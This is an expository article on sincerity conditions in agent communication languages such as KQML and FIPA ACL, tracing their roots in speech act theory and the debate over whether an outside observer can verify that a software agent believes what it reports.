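# Sincerity conditions in agent communication languages and the semantic verification problem

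## Speech acts and the first languages for software agents

An agent communication language (ACL) is a standard set of message types, with stated meanings, for programs built by different people. These programs, called software agents, run without direct human control, act for their owners, and do much of their work by exchanging messages. Two ACLs emerged in the 1990s: the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) and FIPA ACL, named after a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Their designers explained messages in terms of what the sender believes and wants, so an agent that informs another of something ought to believe it. Critics replied that nobody outside an agent can check this, and proposed defining messages by program states or public commitments instead. This is the semantic verification problem, the problem of deciding, as an independent observer,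 whether an agent conforms to the meanings of the language it uses. Developers of language models now face a closely related problem when they require a model not to assert what it believes to be false.

### Saying as doing

The idea of explaining messages through the speaker's state of mind comes from the philosophy of language. In *How To Do Things with Words*, lectures published as a book in 1962, Austin argued that people use speech to promise, warn, order and apologise as well as to describe. A speech act is something a person does by speaking, and the two kinds that matter most for software are informing and requesting.

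In *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, Searle and Vanderveken (1985) write a simple speech act as F(P), a force F applied to a content P. "You will leave the room" and "Leave the room!" have the same content, that the hearer will leave, but the first normally has the force of a prediction and the second the force of an order. Agent messages also have a force and a content.

John Searle had earlier worked out the conditions a speech act must meet to succeed, beginning with promises. Sacramento State's *What is a Speech Act by John Searle* lists the rules. A promise must concern a future act of the speaker. The preparatory rules require that the hearer would rather have the act done than not, that the speaker believes this, and that it is not obvious to both that the speaker would do it anyway. The sincerity rule requires that the speaker intends to do it. The essential rule is that the words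 count as taking on an obligation.

The same scheme applies to simpler utterances. When someone says "It is raining", the preparatory conditions are that the speaker has some grounds for saying so and that the hearer does not obviously know it already. The sincerity condition is that the speaker believes it is raining. The essential condition is that the words count as representing how things are. For "Please shut the door", the preparatory conditions are that the hearer can shut the door and was not obviously about to. The sincerity condition is that the speaker wants the hearer to shut it, and the essential condition is that the words count as an attempt to get the hearer to do so.

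These conditions can fail separately. If two people are standing under one umbrella in a downpour and one tells the other that it is raining, the speaker has made a sincere statement, but it is pointless because a preparatory condition fails. If someone sees a dry street and tells a colleague upstairs that it is raining, to keep the colleague indoors, the sincerity condition fails. The speaker has still made a statement, and the colleague can later complain of a lie. When the essential condition fails, no speech act has been performed. *Speech Acts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a sleeper who mutters a promise to climb the Eiffel Tower and thereby promises nothing. Requests can fail in similar ways. A host who asks a guest to shut the door while hoping that the guest will refuse has still made a request, though an insincere one. If the host wants the door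 shut but hasn't noticed that it already is, the request is sincere but pointless.

A speaker who mistakes a neighbour's sprinkler for rain and says it is raining is sincere but wrong, while a liar who has misjudged the weather may say something true. Honesty here means that a speaker believes what they assert, and truthfulness means that what they assert is true.

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle also identifies the sincerity condition with the psychological state that a speaker *expresses*, whether or not the speaker has it. Someone who lies that it is raining still expresses a belief that it is raining. This is why "I state that it is raining but I do not believe it" sounds wrong, although it contains no contradiction, whereas "She stated that it was raining but did not believe it" is an ordinary report about somebody else.

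### A common language for other people's programs

Computer scientists took up these ideas because they wanted programs to share and reuse what other programs knew. Around 1990 the US defence research agency DARPA began the Knowledge Sharing Effort to work on this problem, and it drew in dozens of researchers from universities and industry. *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language* (Finin, Weber and colleagues, 1993) describes two projects that influenced KQML's design. In one, programs for planning, scheduling and resource control, written in several programming languages and running on different machines, had to work together across a wide network. In the other, the Palo Alto Collaborative Testbed, separate design tools for software, circuits, power, sensors and mechanical parts were used together to design an electromechanical device. Different teams had written the tools,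 and each tool stored its knowledge in its own form.

Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999) explain in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* that the Knowledge Sharing Effort divided its work into three layers. One dealt with translation between the languages in which programs store facts, for which the researchers proposed a common logical notation, the Knowledge Interchange Format. Another dealt with vocabulary. Two programs may use one word for different things, or different words for one thing, so they need a shared ontology, a set of terms with definitions and rules that relate the terms. The last covered what an agent does with a piece of information, whether telling it, asking for it or subscribing to updates on it. KQML was the proposal for this layer.

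Older techniques let one program call a procedure in another, but the caller had to know which procedure to name, and the called program simply ran it. An agent with its own owner and agenda may have reason to decline. Finin and colleagues therefore defined KQML messages through constraints on the sender and left the receiver free to choose its response. They also assumed nothing about how an agent works inside, and described it from the outside as if it kept a store of sentences, its "virtual knowledge base", divided into beliefs and goals. The actual program might be a plain database wrapped in translating code. When an agent *tells* another something, it indicates that the sentence is in its own virtual knowledge base.

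The 1993 draft defined about forty message types this way, in English prose, and left the formal account to a separate paper. The prose definitions left room for doubt. In *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, Sadek, Bretier and Panaget repeated a question that Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had raised about the message type *deny*. If an agent denies a *tell*, does the agent mean that it never told, or that it does not believe what it told? The draft equates a denied *tell* with a report that the sentence is not in the sender's knowledge base. But a programmer has to work out this answer from several entries, and two programmers might reach different answers.

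### From a telephone service to a standard

Sadek and colleagues at France Télécom's research centre in Lannion offered a rival language, Arcol. It came from Artimis, a system they had built to hold conversations with people. The demonstration version used speech recognition and speech synthesis to help telephone callers navigate a directory of voice services. Its reasoning unit represented speech acts in Arcol and planned them like other actions. Because the underlying theory did not depend on whether the other party was a person or a program, the group could remove the parts that handled French or English and offer the rest for communication between agents.

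Sadek and colleagues paired Arcol with a rule of minimal cooperation, under which an agent that recognises another's intention adopts it unless it has some objection. The rule suits a telephone directory, Arcol's original setting, because the company that owns the system has little to gain by misleading callers about its own listings, and a single team writes all the code that has to respect the rules. But people wanted a standard for open systems, where a buyer's agent and a seller's agent could come from competing firms and these conditions need not hold.

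FIPA, which received the proposal, was a non-profit association registered in Geneva, with 56 member organisations by June 2002. Its communication language follows Arcol closely. The *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) lists 22 message types. The four primitive ones, inform, request, confirm and disconfirm, come from the French submission, as does the logic that defines them.

### One message, taken apart

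The message below adapts an example from FIPA's library, with invented names for the two agents and the ontology.

```
(inform
   :sender    weather-station
   :receiver  travel-planner
   :content   "weather(today, raining)"
   :language  Prolog
   :ontology  local-forecasts)
```

The first word is the performative, the part of a message that names its speech act. Philosophers use the term more narrowly, for utterances that succeed because the speaker says so, as in "I hereby request you to turn on the computer". Labrou and colleagues note that KQML extended the term to every type of message, and FIPA kept this usage. The sender and receiver come next. The content is the sentence that the speech act is about, so the performative and content together make up Searle's F(P). The language field identifies the notation of the content, here the programming language Prolog, and the ontology field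 identifies the vocabulary that gives symbols such as "raining" their meaning. FIPA (2002) requires only the performative in its *ACL Message Structure Specification*, though it expects most messages to have a sender, a receiver and content as well.

KQML messages have nearly the same structure, with *tell* in place of *inform*. In an example from Labrou and colleagues, an agent called joe asks a stock server for the price of IBM shares, and the server tells joe that the price is 14. To find out the unit and the exchange, joe has to look at the ontology field, which reads NYSE-TICKS.

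It is easy to check whether a message has the right form. Finin and colleagues set out the grammar of KQML in nine short rules, and a small program can apply them to any message without information about the agent that sent it. The program checks, for example, that the brackets balance and that the performative is on the list. The message above passes such a test regardless of weather-station's internal state or the actual weather.

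### Belief, meaning and conformance

A semantics for an ACL defines what each type of message means, in these languages largely by stating what must be true of the agent that sends it. Sadek and colleagues wrote these conditions precisely using a logic with a belief operator, in which B_i p means "agent i believes p". The operator can be nested, so B_i B_j p means that i believes that j believes p. The position of the negation sign ¬ matters. If p is "it is raining", B_i ¬p means that i believes it is not raining, while ¬B_i p means only that i lacks the belief that it is raining, which would be the case if i had never considered the weather. The logic also includes U_i p, which means that i considers p more likely than not without believing it, and C_i p, which means that i desires p to hold.

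FIPA interpreted B_i p in terms of possible worlds, the various ways things might be. Agent i believes p if p is true in every world that i's beliefs leave open. Under FIPA's rules for belief, which logicians label KD45, an agent believes whatever follows logically from its beliefs, which is why FIPA reads the operator as "implicitly believes". An agent never believes both p and ¬p. It is also never wrong about its own beliefs: if it believes p, it believes that it does, and if it doesn't believe p, it believes that it doesn't. The rules do not require beliefs to be true. An agent running a weather station with a faulty sensor can believe it is raining when the sky is clear, and its report of rain is then honest but false.

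In this notation, the sincerity condition on informing is that agent i may inform another agent of p only if B_i p. FIPA attached other conditions to the act, but this one preserves Searle's requirement that the speaker believe p.

Conformance means that an agent respects the defined meaning of every message it sends. The KQML and FIPA groups both required it. For Finin and colleagues, a program that uses a reserved performative name in a way inconsistent with its definition is not compliant with KQML. FIPA did not require agents to support most of its message types, but an agent that implemented one had to follow its definition. FIPA acknowledged in the standard that it had not solved the problem of conformance testing, which it defined as showing unambiguously that a given program is correct with respect to the formal model. It said it would return to the problem.

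FIPA had also made the problem harder by not requiring an agent to contain a list of its beliefs or goals. An agent's goals and intentions might be explicit entries in its data, or they might be implicit in the running state and built-in assumptions of a simple Java program. This let many kinds of software take part, but it also meant that an inspector who looked inside weather-station might find no item labelled "belief" to compare with the message.

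Suppose travel-planner receives the message about rain and its owner doubts that weather-station follows the standard. The owner can read the message to confirm that it is well formed, and look out of the window to check whether it is true. But the standard requires that weather-station believed it was raining when it sent the message, and the dispute was about what it would take to show that.

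## The view that a message means what its sender believes and intends

The rule that weather-station must believe its own report is part of a larger theory of why agents communicate. A mentalist semantics defines messages by the beliefs and intentions of the agents involved. Under such a semantics, a program chooses what to send the same way it chooses any other action, and the receiver can infer from the message what the sender believed and wanted.

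### Choosing a message as part of a plan

FIPA explains the theory with the example of Harry, who wants to have a barbecue. He needs to know whether it is raining, so he intends to find out. Sally's answer would help him if he asked her whether it is raining, but not if he asked whether she has bought Acme stock today. He cannot count on an answer, because Sally makes her own decisions and may be busy.

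To let a program reason as Harry does, FIPA gave each message type a rational effect (RE) and feasibility preconditions (FP). The RE is the result an agent sends the message to achieve, and the FPs are conditions that must be true of the sender before it may send the message. Planning programs describe physical actions in a similar way. For example, opening a door has the precondition that the door is unlocked and the effect that it is open. The effect of a message, however, usually depends on somebody else. The RE of Harry's question is that Sally tells him about the weather. He asks for that reason, but Sally need not tell him.

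Describing an agent by its beliefs and intentions leaves open how it is programmed. Even Chopra and Singh (2012), who reject mentalist semantics in *Agent Communication* and say that nobody ever used FIPA's version, grant that these terms are a natural way to describe an agent's reasoning without going into its data structures.

A programmer may choose any language and any data structures, but the program's behaviour has to fit FIPA's theory. For FIPA, an intention is a goal that an agent acts on and keeps until it believes it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it. A heating controller that keeps trying to open a valve after its own diagnostics have shown that the valve is jammed has no intention in this sense.

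### The definition of inform

FIPA defines the act of informing as follows.

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
   FP:  B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
   RE:  B_j φ
```

The top line means that agent i informs agent j of φ, which can be any complete statement. The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Bif_j φ is short for B_j φ ∨ B_j ¬φ, so it holds when j believes that φ is true or believes that it is false. Uif_j φ is short for U_j φ ∨ U_j ¬φ, so it holds when j leans toward one of those views without being sure. The FP requires that i believes φ and that i does not believe j already has a view on φ, firm or tentative. The RE is that j believes φ.

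The first part, B_i φ, is the sincerity condition. FIPA counts it among the "ability preconditions" because, on FIPA's view, an agent can only inform another of what it believes. The rest of the FP is a relevance condition, which FIPA links to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims that speakers should give as much information as their listeners need and keep to the point.

Suppose weather-station's sensor registers rain, so weather-station believes that it is raining. It has no information about travel-planner's view of the weather, so it does not believe that travel-planner already has one, and it may send the message. If travel-planner had just reported rain outside its own office, weather-station would still be sincere, but the relevance condition would fail.

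The position of the negation sign also matters. Because it is outside the belief operator, the sender only has to *lack* the belief that the receiver has a view, and FIPA notes that the sender does not have to find out. If the negation were inside the operator, weather-station would have to come to believe that travel-planner had no view before sending each report. Chopra and Singh describe the rule in that stricter form, which overstates what the standard requires.

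If weather-station only thinks rain is probable, it may not inform travel-planner that it is raining, however high the probability, because belief and uncertainty exclude each other in this logic. It may inform travel-planner that it *considers* rain likely, because agents in the logic are always right about their own attitudes, so weather-station believes that it considers rain likely. The condition is lenient, however, in that weather-station can satisfy B_i φ without ever having concluded that it is raining, as long as its other beliefs entail it.

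FIPA provides two related message types, confirm and disconfirm, for when the sender has a belief about the receiver's view. The table assumes that weather-station believes it is raining.

| What weather-station believes about travel-planner | What it may send |
|---|---|
| It has no belief about travel-planner's view | inform: "it is raining" |
| Travel-planner thinks rain likely but is not sure | confirm: "it is raining" |
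| Travel-planner believes, or thinks it likely, that it is not raining | disconfirm: "it is not raining" |
| Travel-planner already believes it is raining | nothing |

FIPA wrote the preconditions so that only one of these acts fits any given case. Every act has the same sincerity condition, that the sender must believe what it wants the receiver to believe, and only the relevance condition varies from act to act.

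The formula above is a working simplification. FIPA's full theoretical version adds conditions on what each agent believes about the other's beliefs, nested without limit. Under one of these conditions, weather-station cannot report rain to travel-planner if it believes travel-planner is convinced that weather-station does not believe the report. Even a sincere sender would fail this condition if it expected the receiver to take its message for a lie.

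Many of the other message types are informs with particular content, so they carry the same condition. When an agent sends *agree*, for example, it informs the receiver that it intends to perform the requested action. The FP therefore requires the sender to believe that it has this intention. An agent believes that it intends something if and only if it does intend it, so it can sincerely agree to deliver a box only if it intends to deliver the box. FIPA thus gets Searle's sincerity condition for promises without a separate rule. Searle's essential condition, that the words count as taking on an obligation, has no counterpart in the formula.

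### Five properties that connect messages to thinking

In an annex to the standard, FIPA lists five properties that connect these definitions to how an agent plans and what observers conclude. Suppose weather-station intends travel-planner to believe that it is raining. By Property 1, weather-station then intends to perform some act that it knows has this rational effect, such as inform, unless it has a reason not to perform one.

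Under Property 2, an agent that intends an act either believes the act is feasible or intends to reach that belief. If weather-station has no current reading, it should therefore consult its sensor before reporting. It can always tell whether it meets the feasibility preconditions for informing, because both concern its own beliefs.

Property 3 is that an agent that intends to perform a communicative act also intends the act's rational effect. This gives requests a sincerity condition that their feasibility preconditions lack. Those preconditions require, among other things, that the sender does not believe the receiver already intends to perform the action, but they do not require the sender to want the action done. The rational effect of a request is that the receiver has performed the action, so an agent that intends to make the request must intend this too. The host who asks a guest to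 shut the door while hoping for a refusal violates Property 3.

The remaining properties concern an agent that observes the message. By Property 4, the observer believes that the sender intends the rational effect. By Property 5, the observer also believes that the feasibility preconditions hold, except any that refer to time.

### What the receiver may conclude

Property 5 lets the receiver infer the sender's belief. Here a is the act in which weather-station (i) informs travel-planner (j) that it is raining (φ). Done(a) means that a has just taken place, and the arrow means "if ... then".

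```
1.  B_j Done(a)               j observes the act
2.  B_j (Done(a) → FP(a))     Property 5
3.  B_j FP(a)                 from 1 and 2
4.  B_j B_i φ                 the sincerity part of FP(a)
```

The step to line 3 relies on the rule that agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs. Line 4 means that travel-planner believes that weather-station believes it is raining. FIPA states the same conclusion in words in the main text, where it says that a receiver may believe that the sender believes the content and wants the receiver to believe it too.

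To get from line 4 to the belief that it is raining, travel-planner needs a premise that none of the properties supplies: if weather-station believes it is raining, then it is. A receiver might reasonably reject this premise if the station had a bad sensor. FIPA makes acceptance depend on the receiver's trust in the "sincerity and reliability of the sender", but by line 4 the receiver has already concluded that the sender is sincere. In the formal model, acceptance therefore depends only on whether the receiver trusts the sender's reliability.

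The difficulty arises when a receiver has evidence that the sender is lying. Suppose travel-planner has seen weather-station's internal records and is certain that weather-station believes the sky is clear. When weather-station reports rain, Property 5 leads travel-planner to believe that weather-station believes it is raining. In this logic no agent can hold contradictory beliefs, and every agent believes this of the others. So travel-planner must either abandon what it learned from the records or deny that weather-station has informed it of anything.

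The claim that an insincere sender has not informed anyone fits FIPA's view that an agent can inform another only of what it believes. But then a message can begin with the word "inform" without its sender having informed anyone, and travel-planner has to determine whether the sender is sincere before it can use Property 5. Searle's account avoids this problem because a liar still makes a statement.

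In a footnote to the definitions of *confirm* and *disconfirm*, FIPA accepts that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but puts such cases beyond the scope of the specification. An agent that wants to keep its beliefs private can send a *refuse* message, which the standard provides for this purpose. Bargaining is harder to deal with, because a seller may gain by misstating its costs or the offers it has received. FIPA's library includes message types for bargaining, illustrated by the sale of 50 boxes of plums, so the footnote excludes a kind of deception that could easily arise when agents use the standard as FIPA intended.

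### Conditions for KQML's tell

KQML had only prose definitions until 1994, when Labrou and Finin proposed a formal semantics for it in *A semantics approach for KQML*. Their later paper, *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, defines the message in which A tells B that X by what must hold for each agent before and after it.

| | Sender A | Receiver B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | A believes X, and knows that B wants an answer to its question | B intends to get that answer |
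| After successful processing | A knows that B has learned of A's belief | B knows that A believes X |

Labrou and Finin write "A believes X" as Bel(A,X). In the earlier paper they describe the sender's preconditions as "A does not lie and B is interested in knowing". They also give each message a completion condition, the state in which it has fulfilled its purpose. For *tell*, this is the same as the receiver's state in the last row.

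The sincerity condition is the same as in FIPA ACL, but the other conditions differ. A FIPA agent may volunteer information as long as it does not believe the receiver already has a view. An agent that follows Labrou and Finin must know that the receiver wants the information, usually because the receiver has asked. However, a tell achieves its purpose once B knows that A believes X, even if B thinks A is mistaken, whereas the rational effect of FIPA's inform is that the receiver believes the content.

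Labrou and Finin also say less about what belief is, and they adopt no axioms for Bel. In the later paper, Bel(A,X) means that X is true for A or that A can prove it, and they offer the mental vocabulary only as a way of viewing an agent. The 1994 paper includes a short Prolog program that shows how little code this requires. The program has no list labelled "beliefs". When it receives a question, it tries to prove the content and replies with *tell* if it succeeds. Otherwise it replies with *deny*, which means that the sender does not believe the content.

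For other kinds of program, the programmer decides what Bel means. Labrou and Finin thought that even a neural network could have a suitable interpretation of Bel, based on its inputs and outputs, and that an agent could state its interpretation in the ontology field of its messages. This makes the language easy for many kinds of program to use, but it also means that two agents can send the same message and satisfy its sincerity condition under different interpretations.

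KQML's original specification, a 1993 draft, did not require any particular form of sincerity or helpfulness. The formal semantics made such demands explicit, with Arcol requiring agents to assert only what they believed and expecting them to cooperate. Chopra and Singh nevertheless list sincerity among KQML's underlying assumptions. This fits Labrou and Finin's version better than the draft, because Labrou and Finin set Searle's sincerity conditions aside by assuming that all agents are "sincere to the best of their ability".

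### Informing as an attempt

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque took the link between speech and planning further by trying to derive speech acts from a general theory of rational behaviour, rather than listing the acts and attaching conditions to each. *Speech Acts and Rationality* derives Searle's conditions on requesting from principles of rationality and an account of imperative sentences based on Grice. The theory 
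distinguishes genuine requests from imperatives that the speaker does not mean.

In later work they defined an attempt, and Smith and Cohen use this definition to define messages in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*. An agent that makes an attempt believes that its goal is not yet achieved, acts to achieve it, and is committed to at least some minimum result. For example, someone who asks a friend to close a door wants the door closed but can only make sure that the friend has heard and understood. If the friend has not heard or understood, one would expect the speaker to ask again.

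For Smith and Cohen, an assertion is an attempt of this kind. When x asserts p to y, x's goal is for y to believe that x believed p. The minimum result is that x and y both believe that x had this goal, each believes that the other believes this, and so on. Neither the goal nor the minimum result requires y to believe p, as in the account of KQML's tell.

This definition does not require x to believe p. A liar also wants the listener to think that the liar believes p, and wants that aim to be apparent, so a lie counts as an assertion, as it does for Searle. Smith and Cohen add sincerity as a separate assumption, under which an agent that wants another to believe something also wants the other to *know* it. Since nobody can know what is false, an agent that satisfies this assumption never wants another to believe a falsehood, though it can still pass on its own mistaken beliefs.

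With this assumption, Smith and Cohen prove that if x and y mutually know that x asserted p, then x believed p beforehand. The assertion shows that x wanted y to believe that x believed p. By the sincerity assumption, x also wanted y to know that x believed p, and so wanted this to be true. Since an agent cannot be wrong about its own beliefs and does not aim at an outcome it thinks is already ruled out, x did believe p. To conclude that x still believes p after speaking, one must also assume that x's beliefs persist and that the assertion did not make p false, as asserting "nobody has spoken today" would.

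This is close to what a receiver concludes from FIPA's Property 5, but the proof shows that the conclusion depends on the sincerity assumption. A receiver that suspects a lie can drop that assumption and still recognise the message as an assertion. Smith and Cohen note that one can model situations in which the assumption does not hold. In this respect, their account is a better version of mentalist semantics than FIPA's.

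The theory also explains why conversations take the course they do. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores had diagrammed a typical conversation about a task, using arrows for steps such as requesting, accepting, refusing and making a counteroffer. Smith and Cohen analysed the same conversation as the formation and break-up of a team. A request commits the requester to the task and to keeping the other party informed, and acceptance commits the other party in turn. A refusal releases the requester. Once the work is finished, the two agents must make this mutually known before the team can disband. Smith and Cohen used these commitments to check the diagram, and concluded that some arrows were correct, some were wrong and others were missing. A diagram of permitted sequences gives no basis for such a judgement unless one also knows what each step is for.

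### Restating an agreed price

Critics found ordinary messages that the mentalist definitions do not allow. Suppose a buyer and a seller have agreed on a price, and the seller's agent wants to close the negotiation with "Okay, so the price is $5". Under FIPA's definition, the seller may not use inform, because it believes that the price is $5 and that the buyer already knows this. It cannot use confirm either, because confirm requires the sender to believe that the receiver is uncertain. Disconfirm applies only when the sender thinks the receiver believes something false or considers it likely.

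The objection applies only to the relevance condition, which restricts what the seller may believe about the buyer. The message fails that condition but satisfies the sincerity condition, B_i φ. The sincerity condition would forbid a seller to state $5 while believing that the parties had settled on $6, and nothing in the example suggests that this is a bad rule.

Deleting the relevance condition from the FP would not be enough, however. By Property 3, a seller that intends to inform the buyer of the price also intends the buyer to believe it. FIPA holds that an agent cannot rationally intend to bring about something it believes is already true. A seller that believes the buyer knows the price therefore cannot intend to inform the buyer of it, whatever the preconditions are. Smith and Cohen's account has the same problem, because an agent that makes an attempt must believe that its goal is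 not yet achieved, and the buyer already believes that the seller believes the price is $5.

FIPA ACL does have a message for closing a deal. With *accept-proposal*, an agent informs another that it intends the other to carry out a proposed action on stated conditions. In FIPA's example, an agent accepts an offer to meet at any time on Tuesday, on the condition that the meeting is at 11.00. The message is permissible because the receiver does not yet know the sender's intention. But if the agent then sends "so, Tuesday at 11.00" to make sure that both have the same arrangement on record, it has the same problem as the seller, because the receiver has already been told its intention.

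People restate agreements to settle what each party can later hold the other to. The rational effect of inform is that the receiver believes the content, which does not capture that purpose. A designer could add a message type for restating agreements whose rational effect is different, such as both parties treating the negotiation as closed. The sender would still have to believe that the price it states is the one they agreed on.

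## The objection that nobody outside can check sincerity

The restated price is a problem only for the relevance condition. The objection to the sincerity condition concerns evidence. When a buyer's firm and a seller's firm each write their own agent, each firm has reason to ask whether the other's agent follows the standard. Under a mentalist semantics, the answer depends on what that agent believes.

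### Conformance as a question about programs

Michael Wooldridge's *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998) stated this objection precisely, and he published a longer version in 2000. He wanted a semantics that would let an independent observer determine whether an agent conforms to it. He began from the fact that an ACL definition restricts the sender. If an agent may send *inform* only when it believes the content, that condition is a specification, a statement of what a program must do. Showing that the agent conforms therefore means showing that its program meets a specification, which is an old problem in computer science.

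For a system of n agents, Wooldridge's framework has 2n+4 components, so weather-station and travel-planner together need eight.

```
Ag              the agents, numbered 1 to n
π_1, ..., π_n   a program for each agent
L_1, ..., L_n   for each agent, the states it can be in
L_C             the communication language, for messages
L_S             the semantic language, for conditions on senders
sem             a rule that assigns each message m a condition sem(m)
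```

In FIPA ACL, L_S is the logic of belief and intention, and sem assigns to each *inform* its feasibility precondition. A state is everything about the agent at one moment. In the model that Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, uses, it consists of the point the program has reached and the contents of its memory. Conformance then comes to this:

```
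π_i conforms if and only if, for every message m
and every state s that π_i can reach:
   if π_i sends m in s, then sem(m) holds in s
```

A very small weather-station shows how the definition works.

```
1   read the sensor; set rain to 1 if wet, 0 if dry
2   if rain = 1, send inform(travel-planner, "it is raining")
3   wait ten minutes, then go to 1
```

Suppose everyone agrees that weather-station believes it is raining exactly when the variable *rain* is 1. Leaving the relevance condition aside, an inspector can establish by reading the program that it conforms, because only line 2 sends the report, and only when *rain* is 1. A broken sensor would affect only whether the reports are true.

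Suppose a programmer replaces line 2 with an instruction to report rain every day at 08:00. If it rains at that time every day for a month, all the messages that month are sincere. The program still does not conform, because it can reach a state in which *rain* is 0 and send the report anyway. A record of sincere messages therefore cannot establish conformance, though a single insincere message refutes it.

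Wooldridge calls a framework verifiable if a mechanical procedure can decide from an agent's program text whether the agent respects the conditions on its messages. He constructed two verifiable frameworks. One states its conditions in propositional logic, which joins whole statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". The other adds an operator for what an agent knows, and defines knowledge in terms of program states. In both, the verification problem is co-NP-complete.

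A problem in this class has short disproofs but may lack short proofs. The standard example is whether a conclusion follows from a set of propositional statements. A disproof needs only one assignment of true or false to the basic statements that makes the whole set true and the conclusion false. A proof may require checking every assignment, and 40 basic statements allow about a trillion. Modern software often finds shortcuts, but not in every case. So an inspector of a verifiable framework can always reach an answer, though it sometimes takes a great deal of computation.

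Wooldridge concluded that KQML and FIPA ACL do not offer even this much. His conclusion and the wider complaint that nobody can check sincerity combine several objections, though readers often treat them as one. Some of these objections are more damaging than others.

### No agreed way to read beliefs off a program

The inspection of weather-station succeeded because of an assumed rule about the variable *rain*. FIPA supplies no such rule, and Wooldridge wrote in 1999 that researchers did not yet understand how to attribute mental states of FIPA's kind to programs. In the framework, sem(m) contains the operator B_i, while a state contains only numbers and a position in the code. Nothing determines whether B_i φ holds in a given state, so even an inspector with the full program and unlimited time could not check it.

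In 1998, Munindar Singh gave the example of an agent called Avi that informs an agent called Bob that it is raining, and asked how anyone could tell whether Avi believes it. If believing it requires Avi's memory to include a data structure labelled "beliefs" with the entry "raining", then most practical programs believe nothing and can never properly inform anyone of anything, because they have no such structure. Even finding the structure would not settle what an agent believes. Two agents with identical lists might behave so differently, because of the rest of their code, that one could not be sure they had the same beliefs.

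Alternatively, one might say that a program such as Avi can have beliefs without listing them. In that case, Singh argued, anyone can claim anything about what Avi believes, and Avi complies with the sincerity condition as long as its designer wants it to. Compliance then depends on how the designer documents the program, and a programmer could make it comply by adding a comment that it is correct. Other message types have the same problem. If Avi requests that Bob make it rain, an inspector would have to find out whether Avi believes Bob can.

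The first half of the dilemma is sound, and FIPA would not have disputed it, since it expressly allowed an agent's goals and intentions to be implicit in ordinary code. The second half goes too far, because what a program does limits what anyone can plausibly claim about its beliefs. If weather-station also runs a greenhouse and closes the roof vents whenever *rain* is 1, its owner would have trouble arguing that it believed the sky was clear at the time. Under FIPA's logic, no agent can believe both p and ¬p, so a station that reports rain to one customer and clear skies to another at the same moment is insincere with at least one of them, whatever the comments in its code say.

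Inspectors can still reach different answers within these limits, however. Suppose the greenhouse vents respond to the variable *rain*, but the sprinklers outside respond to a separate reading of soil moisture, and the station reports rain while it is watering the lawn. An inspector who goes by the variable will call the report sincere, while one who goes by how the station uses its water will doubt it. FIPA gives no reason to prefer either method, so if the inspectors work for opposite sides in a dispute, each can choose the method that favors their side.

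Labrou and Finin's suggestion that an agent announce its own interpretation of belief also makes compliance depend on documentation. But documentation need not be as empty as Singh's comment. An inspector can compare "The station believes it is raining when *rain* is 1" with the code, and the program that reports rain at 08:00 every day fails the comparison. Every program, however, satisfies the interpretation "The station believes whatever it is about to send." Somebody other than the programmer therefore has to decide which interpretations are acceptable, and Singh's point survives in this narrower form.

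This objection alone shows that FIPA's standard is unfinished, not that a standard should avoid referring to beliefs. The standard requires conformance but leaves it undefined for most programs, which is a serious flaw. A mentalist can answer the objection by supplying the missing rule. Wooldridge himself did something close to this in 1999, with a language that refers to what the sender knows and defines knowledge by program states.

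### What no procedure can decide

Even with a rule in place, someone still has to apply it to every state a program can reach, and no procedure can always do this for programs in general. The best-known result of this kind is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning the outputs it produces for its inputs. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given property of this kind, unless the property is trivial, meaning that every program has it or none does.

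Sincerity is not quite a property of this kind. Two programs could send the same messages in response to the same sensor readings and differ in what their memories contain at the time. But one can prove the same result for sincerity directly. Take any program P that does not touch the variable *rain*, and put it inside a weather-station:

```
1   set rain to 0
2   run P until it stops
3   send inform(travel-planner, "it is raining")
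```

If P runs forever, the station sends nothing, so it is never insincere. If P stops, the station reports rain while *rain* is 0, which violates the sincerity condition under the agreed rule. A procedure that could decide whether any given program is sincere could therefore also decide whether any given P eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

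This result rules out a universal test, but an inspector can still verify particular programs, such as the original weather-station program. A standards body could also require programmers to write in a restricted form that makes checking easier, or to submit a proof along with the program. Every real computer has a finite memory, so a procedure could in principle go through all of a program's states, but there can be too many to check one by one. Ten variables of 32 bits each can take about 10^96 combinations of values, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a practical checker has to handle huge groups of states at once.

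FIPA's logic adds a separate source of undecidability. It is a first-order logic, so it can express statements about all or some objects of a kind, and its agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always decide whether one first-order statement follows from others. An inspector might therefore have a complete list of the statements from which weather-station's beliefs follow and still be unable to determine whether it believes φ. A long enough search will find a proof if φ follows from the list, but the search may never end if it doesn't. A designer can avoid this problem by counting as beliefs only what the agent has derived, as in Labrou and Finin's small Prolog program, but this gives up FIPA's idea of implicit belief.

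Wooldridge pressed the computational objection. It applies to any semantics that restricts what programs do, so on its own it proves less than it may seem to. If line 3 above sent a message with a missing bracket, the same argument would show that no procedure can determine in general whether a program will ever send a badly formed message. If line 3 broke a contract, the argument would show that no procedure can determine in general whether a program will ever break a contract. A mentalist can therefore accept the mathematics and point out that rival definitions face the same problem.

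Wooldridge calls syntactic conformance testing trivial, which is true for a message that has already arrived. Any receiver can see that a message is missing a bracket, but not that its sender lacks the belief that sincerity requires. The difference depends on what the receiver can observe, not on computation.

### Programs that the inspector cannot see

Wooldridge's independent observer has the program text, but rival firms seldom share theirs, and a firm that did could not easily prove that it was running the code it disclosed. Singh concluded that the meaning of a message has to be public, so that observers can apply it without looking inside the agents. He argued that a mentalist semantics in effect supposes that agents can read each other's minds, which people have never been able to do. He considered a standard useless if the parties could not use it to find out which agent was at fault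 when an interaction broke down.

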